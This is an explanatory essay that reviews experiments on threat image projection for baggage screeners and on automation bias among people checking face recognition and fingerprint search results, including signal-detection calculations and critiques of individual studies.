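A screener who wrongly clears a bag usually doesn't find out. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know in advance which images will have a threat added.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe threat image projection at one European airport, where the system added fictional threats to images of 2.9 percent of bags. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned immediately whether it was fictional. If it was, the system removed it and the screener examined the bag again; otherwise, staff searched the bag. These systems also notify screeners when they miss a projected threat.

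At many airports, a screener whose detection rate falls below a minimum must take more training and pass a test before returning to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

Some of the images have flaws that can reveal that they are fake. Screeners who rated 600 images for that study judged that 34 percent had a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. In a later experiment with 83 screeners, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers estimated that removing the flaw that helped screeners most, threats lying at odd angles to everything around them, would raise the share of missed threats only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. Easy bags distorted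 the scores more, as excluding the least cluttered images lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points.

### Does it improve detection or prevent over-reliance?

The best evidence that inserting extra targets helps people find rare ones comes from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). The participants were students looking for letters instead of weapons. In one experiment, 81 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in about 10 percent of the ordinary displays. The researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a target, 40 with one letter and 10 with the other.

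In the ordinary displays, students' detection of the more frequently inserted letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. Their detection of the other letter rose from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, which could have been chance. In another experiment, detection of a letter that never appeared in the extra displays did not improve. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often, which may explain the difference.

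If the same is true of baggage, inserting many guns would do little to help screeners detect explosives. An airport would need to insert the kinds of threat it most wants them to find, including awkward ones such as bare explosives. But real weapons vary much more than letters, and screeners may learn to look for weapons in general.

Immediate feedback seems to be less important than the insertions. Even students who received no feedback got better at detecting the frequently inserted letter, probably because they came to expect it more often. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because people who miss a target can't adjust their expectations unless they learn it was there.

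Evidence from airports is weaker. Becker and colleagues cite earlier research in which airports that had adopted threat image projection detected more threats than airports that had not. Other differences between the airports, such as better training, could explain this result. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners over four years and found that detection rose. The screeners may have become better at finding threats, or just familiar with the stored images.

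Projection scores reflect real ability to some extent. Buser and colleagues compared them with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry actual prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79 percent of the items. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's projection score was associated with nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test. This supports using the scores to identify who needs training, but it doesn't show that projection improved anyone's performance.

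There is even less evidence on whether projection stops screeners from depending on automatic detection. The machines in the Buser study had no automatic explosives detection, and Becker's students worked without an aid, so neither study could test this. Showing some of the projected bombs without a frame might help, because people who had experienced missed alarms in control-room training later kept a closer watch. Projection could also create a new form of over-reliance. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who sees threats only through projection may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fictional threat.

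### Why police reviewers rarely get the same feedback

An airport can immediately tell a screener whether they judged a fake threat correctly, because the system added it to the bag's image. If the suspicious object is real, a colleague can open the bag and find out within minutes whether it is dangerous.

A police reviewer comparing a shop camera's image with a candidate list has no known answer to check against, because the search is meant to identify the person. An alibi or a confession may show months later whether the reviewer was right, but the investigator may never tell the reviewer. If the reviewer rejects the right candidate, there may be no arrest and nothing to reveal the mistake.

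A force could get around this by mixing in searches for volunteers whose identities it already knows, including some who have no photograph in the database. Border agencies could similarly add staged impostors, since real ones are also rare. The reviewer would then learn immediately whether they had accepted a stranger or rejected the right person, as a screener does after a projected threat.

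## Judging face pairs after seeing the computer's answer

In a laboratory, researchers can show participants two face photographs and a computer's answer about whether they show the same person. Because the researchers know the identities and control when the computer's answer is wrong, they can count how many participants follow it. Most of these experiments imitate a passport gate, with one pair of faces and an answer already on the screen.

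### Labels that people could not ignore

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed 210 pairs of faces to 30 students at the University of Kent. Each pair combined a studio portrait with a student card photo, and in all but 15 pairs both showed the same person. A coloured label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The researchers chose the labels themselves, making 60 percent right, 20 percent wrong and 20 percent "unresolved". They told the students that some labels were wrong and asked them to ignore all the labels.

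Another 30 students did the same task but were told that most labels were right and some were wrong, so they should check each pair carefully before answering.

| Instruction and type of pair | Judged correctly with a right label | With "unresolved" | With a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels: same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels: different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
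| Check the labels: same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the labels: different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Students who were trying to ignore the labels still did better with right labels than with wrong ones. Neither result differed reliably from their result with "unresolved" labels, so it isn't clear whether the wrong labels hurt, the right ones helped, or both. Wrong labels more clearly hurt the students who were checking. They recognised 69 percent of the pairs showing two different people when the label read "unresolved", but only 48 percent when it read "same".

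Right labels outnumbered wrong ones by three to one, so we can calculate the overall effect on the students who checked. They judged about 80 percent of same-person pairs correctly when the label included an answer, compared with 74 percent when it didn't. For pairs of strangers, they were right about 65 percent of the time with an answer and 69 percent without one. At a border, that would mean fewer honest travellers held up and perhaps a few more impostors let through, though the evidence on impostors is limited to 15 pairs of strangers per student.

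These students overruled 15 percent of the correct labels on same-person pairs and 30 percent of those on pairs of strangers. Fysh and Bindemann suspected that early wrong labels had made the students distrust the rest, so they gave a further 30 students feedback on the first 70 pairs and no wrong labels until the last 70. In that last block, accuracy on strangers was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a correct one. But each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of strangers, so the accuracy with wrong labels is based on only 30 answers. The feedback had also taught the students that nearly every pair matched. Their accuracy was as low as 40 percent even on strangers labelled "unresolved", where the label wasn't misleading them.

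### A lower bar for a match

One possible explanation is that labels draw people's attention away from the faces, which would lower d′. Howard and colleagues tested this with 376 volunteers at a biometrics test centre in Maryland.

Each volunteer judged 12 test pairs in a paper booklet, and half the pairs showed two different people. The researchers had used commercial face recognition software to pick hard pairs. Two extra pairs showed celebrities, and the researchers dropped the 33 people who misjudged them, which left 343. Of these, 120 saw no labels, 103 saw labels that supposedly came from a computer, and 120 saw labels that supposedly came from a person. The labels were actually arbitrary and right half the time. Each pair was labeled "same person" in some booklets and "different people" in others, so if people answered differently under the two labels, the label had to be the cause.

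| Label beside the pair | Same-person pairs called "same" | Different-person pairs called "same" | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.40 | 0.18 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.26 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.37 | 0.27 |

The last two columns follow from the first two. For pairs labelled "same person", the hit rate of 0.72 converts to a z of 0.583 and the false alarm rate of 0.25 to −0.674:

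d′ = 0.583 − (−0.674) = 1.26

c = −½[0.583 + (−0.674)] = 0.05

For pairs labelled "different people", the rates of 0.66 and 0.17 convert to 0.412 and −0.954:

d′ = 0.412 − (−0.954) = 1.37

c = −½[0.412 + (−0.954)] = 0.27

Howard and colleagues worked from unrounded rates and published values within 0.02 of these.

The difference in d′ between the two labels is only 0.11, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The response criterion differs by 0.22, and its intervals don't overlap. So the label mainly changed how similar two faces had to look before the volunteers called them a match. This is evidence against the attention explanation, although it doesn't rule out a small loss of attention.

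The lower bar led volunteers to accept about six more of every 100 pairs of strangers. They accepted 25 when the pairs were labelled "same person", while people who saw no label accepted 19. Roughly three quarters of the 25 would therefore have been accepted anyway, because the faces looked alike. Someone who reviewed the 25 mistakes afterwards might attribute all of them to automation bias, because each volunteer had agreed with a wrong label.

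### Does it matter that a computer gave the answer?

The labels that supposedly came from a person had about the same effect. Volunteers mistook strangers for the same person more often when the label was "same" than when it was "different", by 8.7 percentage points when the label was attributed to a computer and 8.3 points when it was attributed to a person. This was so even though, beforehand, 18 percent of those asked about a human said they did not trust one to identify someone, compared with 8 percent of those asked about a computer.

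The experiment suggests that people generally lean towards any answer they have already been shown, so this may not be automation bias. It found no sign that the computer had an extra effect, but with only about a hundred people in each group, it can't rule out a modest one.

I would still expect machines to matter in ways that a paper booklet can't reproduce.

A real system answers every case instantly and builds up a track record over months, which no colleague does in quite the same way. But if officers are swayed mainly by seeing an earlier answer, a second officer who can see the first one's verdict will be swayed too.

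### Aided people against the machine alone

Labels that are right half the time can show that people are swayed, but not whether a good system would help them. Carragher and Hancock (2022) tested this in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, which reports five online experiments with 608 British adults in the final analyses. Each person judged 84 pairs alone and then 84 more. For the second set, most participants saw a line reading "Computer says", followed by "same" or "different", while a control group saw that the computer was offline.

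The answers came from a real face recognition network. It had judged all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers created mistakes by reversing some of its answers. In the first four experiments, they chose the pairs that scored closest to the network's threshold, the ones it had come nearest to getting wrong. In the last, they chose pairs that people found especially easy or especially hard.

| Computer's answers | Computer alone | People alone | Same people with the computer |
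|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Accurate, with a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Fairly accurate, accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Fairly accurate, accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Poor, accuracy stated | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Poor, accuracy not stated | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
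| Wrong only on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Every computer that was right at least 90 percent of the time improved people's accuracy, by about 7 to 10 percentage points. The control groups didn't improve, so practice can't explain the gain. But people with an accurate computer always did worse than the computer alone.

Most of that shortfall came from people overruling the computer's correct answers. In the first experiment, the computer made two mistakes in 84 pairs, and people working with it made about 14. Even if they accepted both of the computer's mistakes, they must have rejected about 12 of its correct answers, although the researchers had told them it was right 97.6 percent of the time.

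Participants also accepted some of the computer's errors. When it wrongly labelled two strangers as the same person, accuracy on those pairs fell by 15 percentage points from the unaided level (12 points after allowing for a small drop in the control group). That experiment included only two such pairs, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

The results from the computer that failed only on easy pairs are better evidence of over-reliance. At least 89 percent of people had judged each of these pairs correctly when unaided. Contrary to Carragher and Hancock's prediction, people did not catch the mistakes and outperform the machine. Accuracy on the easy pairs dropped when the computer's answer was wrong, though by less than on the hard ones, so some people evidently gave up a judgement they could have made correctly alone.

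The low-accuracy computer did not measurably harm people's judgments, even when they had been told only that it was right on "most" trials. They seem to have noticed that its answers often didn't fit the faces. Neither stating the computer's accuracy nor adding a similarity score made a detectable difference to how well people used its answers.

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports a later experiment in which 160 Americans judged 40 face pairs alone and 40 with help from a computer that was right 95 percent of the time. Average accuracy rose from 82.2 to 91.3 percent with the computer's help. The 130 people who said they trusted the computer gained a median of 10 percentage points, and the 30 who didn't gained 6.25. Before using it, participants expected to score 81.5 percent on average with its help, although they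 could have scored 95 percent by copying its answers.

The link with trust is a correlation, and it is unsurprising because almost anyone who defers more to a machine that is right 95 percent of the time will score higher. The result would look different if the test had counted only the strangers people wrongly accepted.

### Masks and difficult photographs

People rely more on the computer's answer when the faces are hard to see. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the Maryland test with a grey mask drawn over the lower part of one face in each pair. The labels were again right only half the time.

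With uncovered faces, volunteers mistook two different people for the same person in 21 percent of pairs labelled "same" and 16 percent of those labelled "different". With masks, the figures were 33 and 13 percent. The difference in response bias (c) between the two labels was 0.21 with uncovered faces, close to the earlier result, and 0.45 with masks.

Masks cut the volunteers' accuracy from about 80 percent to between 63 and 70 percent, but their confidence averaged 1.88 with or without masks, on a scale where 3 meant absolute certainty. They apparently didn't realise how much less they could see. That is more worrying than their greater reliance on the software, which is not foolish in itself when half the face is covered.

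Barragan and colleagues then told 334 other volunteers, all judging masked faces, that the algorithm was right either 65 or 95 percent of the time. The difference in c shrank to 0.16 in the 65 percent group and 0.25 in the 95 percent group, which the researchers take as a sign that knowing about errors reduces the bias. The comparison is indirect because the 50 people who heard no accuracy figure were in the earlier study, and the researchers report a reliable difference only for the 65 percent group. The information did not improve accuracy in either group.

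Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, varied the difficulty of the face pairs and the accuracy of the machine. Their 320 online participants gave an answer, saw the machine's suggestion and could then change their answer. On the harder pairs, a machine that was right 95 percent of the time raised participants' accuracy from 58 to 65 percent, while one that was right only 5 percent of the time lowered it from 54 to 38 percent. On the easier pairs, the less accurate machine lowered accuracy by only three percentage points. People working on the easier pairs rated that machine as less useful than the more accurate one, but those working on the harder pairs rated the machines about equally useful.

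No agency would buy a system that is wrong 95 percent of the time, but a run of blurred images might cause a period of wrong answers that an officer couldn't detect. However, the study had only 20 people in each condition, and in four fifths of the pairs both faces belonged to the same person. Most of the wrong advice was therefore to reject a true match, so the study provides little evidence about people accepting false ones.

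### False matches that no label caused

A weakness of all these experiments is that the researchers put wrong labels on pairs that good software would usually get right, whereas real false matches tend to involve two people who look very much alike. Barragan and colleagues acknowledge that a modern commercial algorithm would have classified all their pairs correctly.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, instead used false matches made by commercial algorithms. They ran nearly nine million comparisons through four algorithms and picked out pairs of different people with high similarity scores. Then 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs each, without seeing any algorithm's answer.

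At the loosest settings tested, where an algorithm wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, the volunteers missed 8.5 percent of its false matches. At the strictest settings, where it wrongly matches between one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs, they missed 21 percent. Misses therefore more than doubled, while detection fell from about 91 to 79 percent, not by more than half as the paper states. The volunteers' sensitivity fell from 1.81 to 1.24, so the faces falsely matched at the strictest settings were harder to tell apart.

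Automation bias cannot explain any of these misses, because the volunteers saw no answer from the computer. A wrong "same" on the screen would presumably have caused more.

Despite this finding, strict thresholds still reduce the number of false matches that reviewers miss. Moving from the loosest range to the strictest cuts the number of false matches about a hundredfold and makes reviewers about two and a half times as likely to miss each one, so they miss roughly 40 times fewer overall. But reviewers are a weaker safeguard against the remaining false matches than tests on ordinary pairs would suggest.

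### Is distrust as costly as trust?

Carragher and Hancock's results support an objection to concern about automation bias. If people who see the computer's answer make 14 mistakes where the computer makes two, and most of the 14 come from overruling it, then warning reviewers to be more sceptical could lead to more mistakes. On this view, disuse (rejecting the computer's correct answers) is a more common problem than automation bias.

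One objection to relying on average accuracy is that it counts all mistakes equally. Wrongly rejecting a true match may send a traveller to a staffed desk for a few minutes, while accepting a false one may put an innocent person in a cell.

Human review can lower overall accuracy while reducing the number of innocent people put at risk by false matches. Suppose a system reports 1,000 matches, of which 980 are right and 20 wrong, and untrained reviewers check them as well as Edakoth's volunteers did. Those volunteers caught 79 percent of the hardest false matches but accepted only 67 percent of the true ones. The reviewers would reject about 16 of the 20 false matches and about 323 true ones. Accuracy would fall from 98 to 67 percent, but four innocent people would be at risk instead of 20.

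Stopping each false match would mean rejecting about 20 true ones. That ratio is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers had picked hard same-person pairs, and three quarters of the pairs in the test showed different people, which may have encouraged participants to answer "different". Still, a police force might accept that trade-off before an arrest, while an airport with a queue might not.

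Signal detection theory helps to separate the two sides of the dispute. Assume that same-person and different-person pairs are equally common, that both errors cost the same, and that the machine's mistakes have nothing to do with how alike the faces look to a person. If the machine is right with probability p, an ideal reviewer's criterion should be higher after "different" than after "same" by

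gap in c = 2 ln[p / (1 − p)] / d′

With masked faces, the volunteers in Barragan's study had a d′ of about 1. The ideal shift for a machine that is right 65 percent of the time is then about 1.2, but volunteers told that figure shifted by 0.16. For a machine that is right 95 percent of the time, the ideal is about 5.9, which means following it nearly every time, but volunteers told that figure shifted by 0.25. The ideal is too high for real systems, whose mistakes tend to involve similar faces, and the volunteers may have noticed that the labels were much less accurate than advertised. Even so, they gave the machine far less weight than its stated accuracy warranted.

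If a false match does k times as much harm as a missed one, the ideal reviewer raises the criterion by ln(k) / d′ after either answer, so the gap between the two criteria stays the same. If the machine is right 95 percent of the time and a false match is 19 times as harmful, the two adjustments cancel out when the machine answers "same". The reviewer should then demand as much likeness as someone who has no machine and considers both errors equally harmful. The danger of a false arrest is therefore a good reason to raise the criterion, but it doesn't justify ignoring the machine's answer.

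People can therefore rely on a machine too little on average but too much in the cases that do the most harm. Barragan and colleagues recommend scoring false matches and missed matches separately. This would at least show which of the two a warning or training course has changed.

### From volunteers to officers

Officers might look harder than the volunteers because an officer's mistakes have consequences, while a volunteer loses nothing by accepting a stranger. But officers might also look less hard, because they could work for months without seeing the computer accept an impostor. Under European border guidance, which Carragher and Hancock cite, passport gates should accept fewer than one impostor in 1,000. The volunteers saw several wrong answers within 20 minutes, which gave them reason to stay suspicious. A short test can't measure how months of correct answers affect someone's checking.

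Working conditions also differ. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people rely more on the machine's answer when they are hurried, and *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* examines cases where impostors are as rare as they are at a real border. Carragher and Hancock describe earlier research in which passport officers as a group did no better than untrained people, so using professionals might change the results less than one would hope.

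Unlike the volunteers, officers can also question a traveller or check where a suspect was at the time of the crime. A test with only two photographs measures how well people compare faces after seeing the computer's answer, but not whether an officer would go on to look for other evidence.

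## Picking a suspect from a computer's list of similar faces

After a search for a shoplifter, a police reviewer may have to compare 50 faces with one blurred still. The reviewer has to decide whether the shoplifter is on the list and, if so, which face is the right one, while an officer at a passport desk only has to decide whether two faces belong to the same person.

The strangers on a candidate list are also harder to rule out than the strangers in most face-matching tests. Researchers who pair faces by hand choose from a fairly small collection of photographs, while face recognition software searches a database that may hold millions of people and returns the few who look most like the person in the probe image.

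A police identity parade puts one suspect among several people whom the police know to be innocent, so a witness who picks one of them has visibly made a mistake. A candidate list lacks this safeguard because everyone on it is a possible suspect, and whoever the reviewer picks becomes a lead. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) call this "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer", a phrase they borrow from research on eyewitnesses.

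### Eight faces from a million passports

When someone applies for an Australian passport, software searches for existing passports that show the same face under another name, and an officer looks through the results. White, Dunn and colleagues built a test from this task for *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). They ran real application photographs against a database of more than a million passport pictures and kept the eight faces the software ranked highest. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with the applicant's own earlier passport photo. They shuffled the faces in every list so that test-takers couldn't follow the software's ranking.

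Thirty-six students each judged 300 lists, at about ten seconds per list. They were right on 45 percent of the lists for adults, 41 percent for adolescents and 39 percent for children.

That is much better than choosing at random between the eight faces and "not there", which would be right 11 percent of the time. But answering "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent. That strategy would never catch a fraudster, so the comparison isn't an argument for dropping the check, but it suggests how often the students picked a face when they should have picked somebody else or nobody. One of the researchers wrote in Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) that the average person makes an error on one list in two and chooses the wrong person 40 percent of the time. If both figures cover the same decisions, about four in five errors were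 choices of an innocent person.

In a second experiment, White and colleagues tested 24 passport officers who regularly check candidate lists, seven specialist examiners who investigate suspected fraud, and 48 untrained people. Each participant judged 180 lists, with up to 18 seconds for each.

The passport officers were right on 48.1 percent of the lists, the untrained people on 47.6 percent, and the examiners on 69.1 percent. The officers had worked at the passport office for eight years on average, and those with longer service did no better.

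The examiners picked the right face 18 percentage points more often than the untrained group when it was on the list, and rejected the whole list 25 points more often when it wasn't. They wrongly answered "not there" about as often as everyone else, so their advantage came from picking fewer wrong faces. Caution alone can't explain this, because more cautious reviewers would also have missed the right face more often. The examiners seem to have been better at seeing differences between similar people. The size of their advantage is uncertain because there were only seven of them. The time limit may have held them back, since earlier studies found that examiners' skill shows most when they can look for longer.

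### Were the look-alikes to blame?

In an older test by Bruce and colleagues, which White's paper describes, people looked for a young man among ten good photographs and made errors about 30 percent of the time. People made far more errors with the passport lists, even though those had fewer faces. Ageing explains some of the difference, because Bruce's photographs were taken minutes apart, while the adults' two passport pictures were taken nearly ten years apart on average.

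But ageing can only explain mistakes on lists that include an older picture of the applicant, and the students and officers also did badly on lists without one. White and colleagues blame the software's ability to search an enormous database, which filled the lists with closer look-alikes than any researcher would find by hand.

Another result gives some support to the same conclusion. People usually make more mistakes with faces of another race, yet in mostly white Australia, participants did worse on passport lists when the applicant was white. They judged 48.1 percent of those lists correctly, compared with 52.3 percent for other applicants. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more faces to search for a white applicant's lookalikes. It may also have been better at choosing white faces that people would confuse. The difference is small and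 the researchers noticed it only afterwards, so I wouldn't give it much weight.

Most of these errors look like a limit of perception under time pressure. None is evidence of automation bias, because participants were given no recommended answer or ranking. Being shown eight faces may in itself have encouraged people to pick one, but the experiment had no comparison group that could show this.

White and colleagues suggest halving the software's benchmark score to estimate the accuracy of software and reviewer together. In a US government test, the software put the right person among its top eight matches about 90 percent of the time, so the estimate would be 45 percent. This is only a rough guide, because the reviewers' 50 percent error rate combines lists that contain the right person with lists that don't, and the chance of catching a fraudster depends only on the lists that do.

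Real lists also contain the right person far less than half the time. White's paper cites an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. At that rate, an officer who checks 60 lists a day, the average for these officers, would meet a fraudulent applicant about once in seven working days. The correct answer for almost all the remaining lists is "not there", and a rare match, like a rare weapon in a bag, is easy to miss. An investigator searching custody photographs for a known local thief would find the right person on the list much more often, so the passport figures don't transfer directly to police work.

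Software has also improved. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) notes that the passport test used a face matcher from before deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks. A current system would put the right person on the list more often, and the other faces on the list would probably look more like that person.

### Longer lists and slower answers

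Agencies choose how many faces the software returns. A longer list is more likely to include the right person, but it also includes more wrong people who could be picked by mistake.

Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested how the length of a candidate list affects reviewers, first with novices and then with experienced face examiners employed by the Australian government. The examiners' lists had 10, 50 or 100 images. In both groups, lists of 100 led to more false alarms and fewer correct picks. People also took longer over them and were less confident in their answers.

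A reviewer can miss the right person in a long list even though the software has found them. Whether the extra faces are worth that risk depends on how often a shorter list would leave the right person out. In the benchmark test that White and colleagues describe, leading software searched 1.6 million police photographs and put the right person in its top ten for 80 to 97 percent of the people it looked for, depending on the system. Extending the list to 100 faces could have added the right person for at most another 3 percent of people with the best system and 20 percent with the worst.

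The benchmark used posed police photographs. With a still from a ceiling camera, the right person would rank lower, which is a reason to ask for a longer list. But a poor still also makes every face on the list harder to judge. In the case of Robert Williams, whom police in Michigan wrongly arrested, the list had 243 images, and the examiner picked the ninth.

Heyer's participants gave their correct answers quickly. The researchers' explanation is that people either recognise the right face early in the search or fail to find it and start guessing. A reviewer who picks face number 37 after ten minutes may therefore deserve less confidence than one who picks number 4 after a few seconds. Telling reviewers to hurry wouldn't necessarily help, because it wouldn't make the hard lists easier.

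### Drawn to the first entry

The order of a candidate list and the scores printed beside the faces could both encourage automation bias. The first face is the one the computer scored as most similar, and a reviewer who assumes the computer is probably right may judge that face leniently and skim the rest. People also tend to favour the first of several options even when the order is random, so a reviewer may be more likely to pick the first face whatever they think of the software.

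The best-known evidence comes from fingerprints. Police laboratories search a mark from a crime scene against a database, and an examiner compares the mark with each print on the resulting list. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, sent 3,680 such lists to 23 working examiners, who believed they were doing ordinary casework. That belief is a great strength of the study, since people who know they are being tested for bias may behave unusually well.

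*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) is a longer account of the research. Each examiner received 160 marks of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 prints. About half of the lists contained the matching print, which the researchers placed first, near the top, near the bottom or last. Different examiners received the same mark with the match in different places, so if they treated the same print differently, its position had to be the reason.

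Examiners spent longest on the matching print when it came first on the list. They failed to identify it between 26 and 31 percent of the time, and its position made no reliable difference to that rate. The researchers found an effect of position only when they took time into account. Among the quickest comparisons, examiners were more likely to miss a match lower down the list than one at the top, but position mattered less among slower comparisons.

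The examiners also wrongly marked 49 non-matching prints as matches, mostly prints in the first two places on the list. In 37 of these cases, the examiner had marked more than one print on the same list, which can't be correct and was probably a misclick. The other 12 errors, about one for every 300 of the 3,680 lists, were also clustered near the top.

The ranking may not have caused the false identifications. The researchers had moved the matching print but left the others in the software's order, so the highest non-matching print was usually also the most similar one. It may have fooled examiners because it looked like the mark. Dror and Wertheim reply that some of the errors occurred on lists where the true match was further down, and that an examiner guided by similarity alone would have chosen the true match. I don't find this decisive. The examiners had to judge every print separately,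 and they failed to identify more than a quarter of the true matches. One of them could easily have missed the true match and, for unrelated reasons, wrongly matched a similar print.

Two follow-up experiments did shuffle some of the lists completely. In the first, examiners missed more matches when the order was random. False identifications again clustered at the top of the list, but the analysis pools shuffled and unshuffled lists, so it doesn't settle the question either. In the second, neither shuffling nor position had a simple effect on missed matches. Stretching the scores so that the best candidates stood out more had no simple effect on misses in either experiment. There is good evidence that rank changes how examiners spend their time, but the evidence that it changes their conclusions is weaker than later papers often imply.

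Giving the top entry more attention may even be sensible. If the software usually ranks a true match first, an examiner with limited time should look hardest there. Dror and Wertheim accept this, and say that researchers would need to find out whether the ranking helps more than it harms before anyone removed it. (At least one fingerprint unit is considering hiding the scores and shuffling its lists, according to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*.)

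Face reviewers may be more likely to favor the first entry than these examiners were. The examiners had to compare every print on the list, even after finding a match, and could answer "inconclusive" when they weren't sure. A reviewer who can stop at the first plausible face might never look at the right one.

### Random scores, equal choices

Stewart and Kukucka tested whether confidence scores affect how people compare faces. They asked 149 American adults to act as examiners and compare a suspect, filmed by a real surveillance camera, with three candidates. The researchers had found the candidates by searching the internet for similar-looking people, so all three were presumably innocent. A mock computer display showed "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, which the researchers had randomly assigned to the candidates.

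A second task used a different suspect and three new candidates. The display showed no scores, only a description of each man. One had earlier convictions for similar crimes, another had been in prison when this crime happened, and the third had served in the Coast Guard. These descriptions were also assigned at random.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much each candidate looked like the suspect, then said which candidate, if any, had committed the crime.

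| Information beside the face | Average likeness rating | Share of all picks |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

People who saw a score of 98 beside a face rated it as more like the suspect than people who saw an 84 beside the same face. But their choice of culprit did not follow the scores. Of the 110 people who named a culprit in that task, 38 chose the candidate with a score of 98, 35 chose the one with 90 and 37 chose the one with 84.

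The paper's abstract reports the effect on ratings but omits the lack of an effect on picks, which the article itself states plainly. The picks matter more to a police force because officers follow up on the person the reviewer names. The experiment found no automation bias in the picks, but there were only 110 of them. The true share going to the face with the highest score could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 43 percent, so the experiment might have missed a modest bias.

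It is odd that the scores could change how alike two faces seemed but not whom people accused. Perhaps participants used the score to help with the rating, which is also a number, but relied on their own judgment when they had to name someone. The three scores may also have been too close together, since even 84 out of 100 sounds like a good match to someone who doesn't know how the scale works. The design can't fully separate the effect of score from that of position, because the candidate with 98 always came first and the one with 84 always came last. The order may therefore have caused some of the difference in ratings. This makes the even spread of picks more striking, because the top candidate had both the highest score and the first position.

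Criminal history did change whom people picked. Of the 84 people who named someone in the second task, 43 chose the man with convictions for similar crimes, about twice as many as chose either of the other two. His likeness rating was only slightly higher than theirs, so people seem to have reasoned that he was the kind of man who would commit the crime.

This is not automation bias in the strict sense, because the information came from a police record and not from the software's judgement, though the same screen may show both. Such details can also sway professionals. In an earlier study that Stewart and Kukucka cite, fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their own previous judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

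A person's record of robbery is relevant to whether they committed another one, but it has no bearing on whether two photographs show the same face. If a reviewer lets the record influence the comparison, and a detective then cites the record alongside the "match" as a second reason for suspicion, the police have counted one piece of evidence twice.

The two tasks aren't directly comparable. The score task used only white faces and the record task only Black faces. Most participants were white and may have found the Black faces harder to tell apart, and people rely more on outside information when a judgement is difficult. Stewart and Kukucka also suggest that a short story about someone may influence people more than a number does.

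Many participants were not paying close attention either. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a short quiz about what they had seen, and 22 people accused the man who had been in prison at the time of the crime, an alibi that a working detective would presumably notice.

Perhaps the most worrying result is that 74 percent of people in the score task and 57 percent in the record task named a culprit from three innocent men. People in a pilot study hadn't found any of the three very similar to the suspect. Nobody did the tasks without scores or records, so the experiment can't show whether these encouraged people to pick someone or whether people just expect a list of suspects to contain the culprit.

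### Better software leaves harder mistakes

Weak software fills a list partly with people whom a reviewer can dismiss at a glance. Better software leaves those people out, so the strangers who remain really do look like the person being searched for. Clothier and colleagues ask in the title of a 2024 paper whether contemporary algorithms are making human comparison worse. Edakoth and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that newer algorithms can make review more difficult.

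Edakoth's own experiment supports the worry. Without seeing a computer's answer, reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5 percent of the false matches in the loosest threshold band and 21 percent in the strictest. The published d′ and c imply that they accepted about 10 percent in the middle band, so most of the increase came between the middle and strictest bands.

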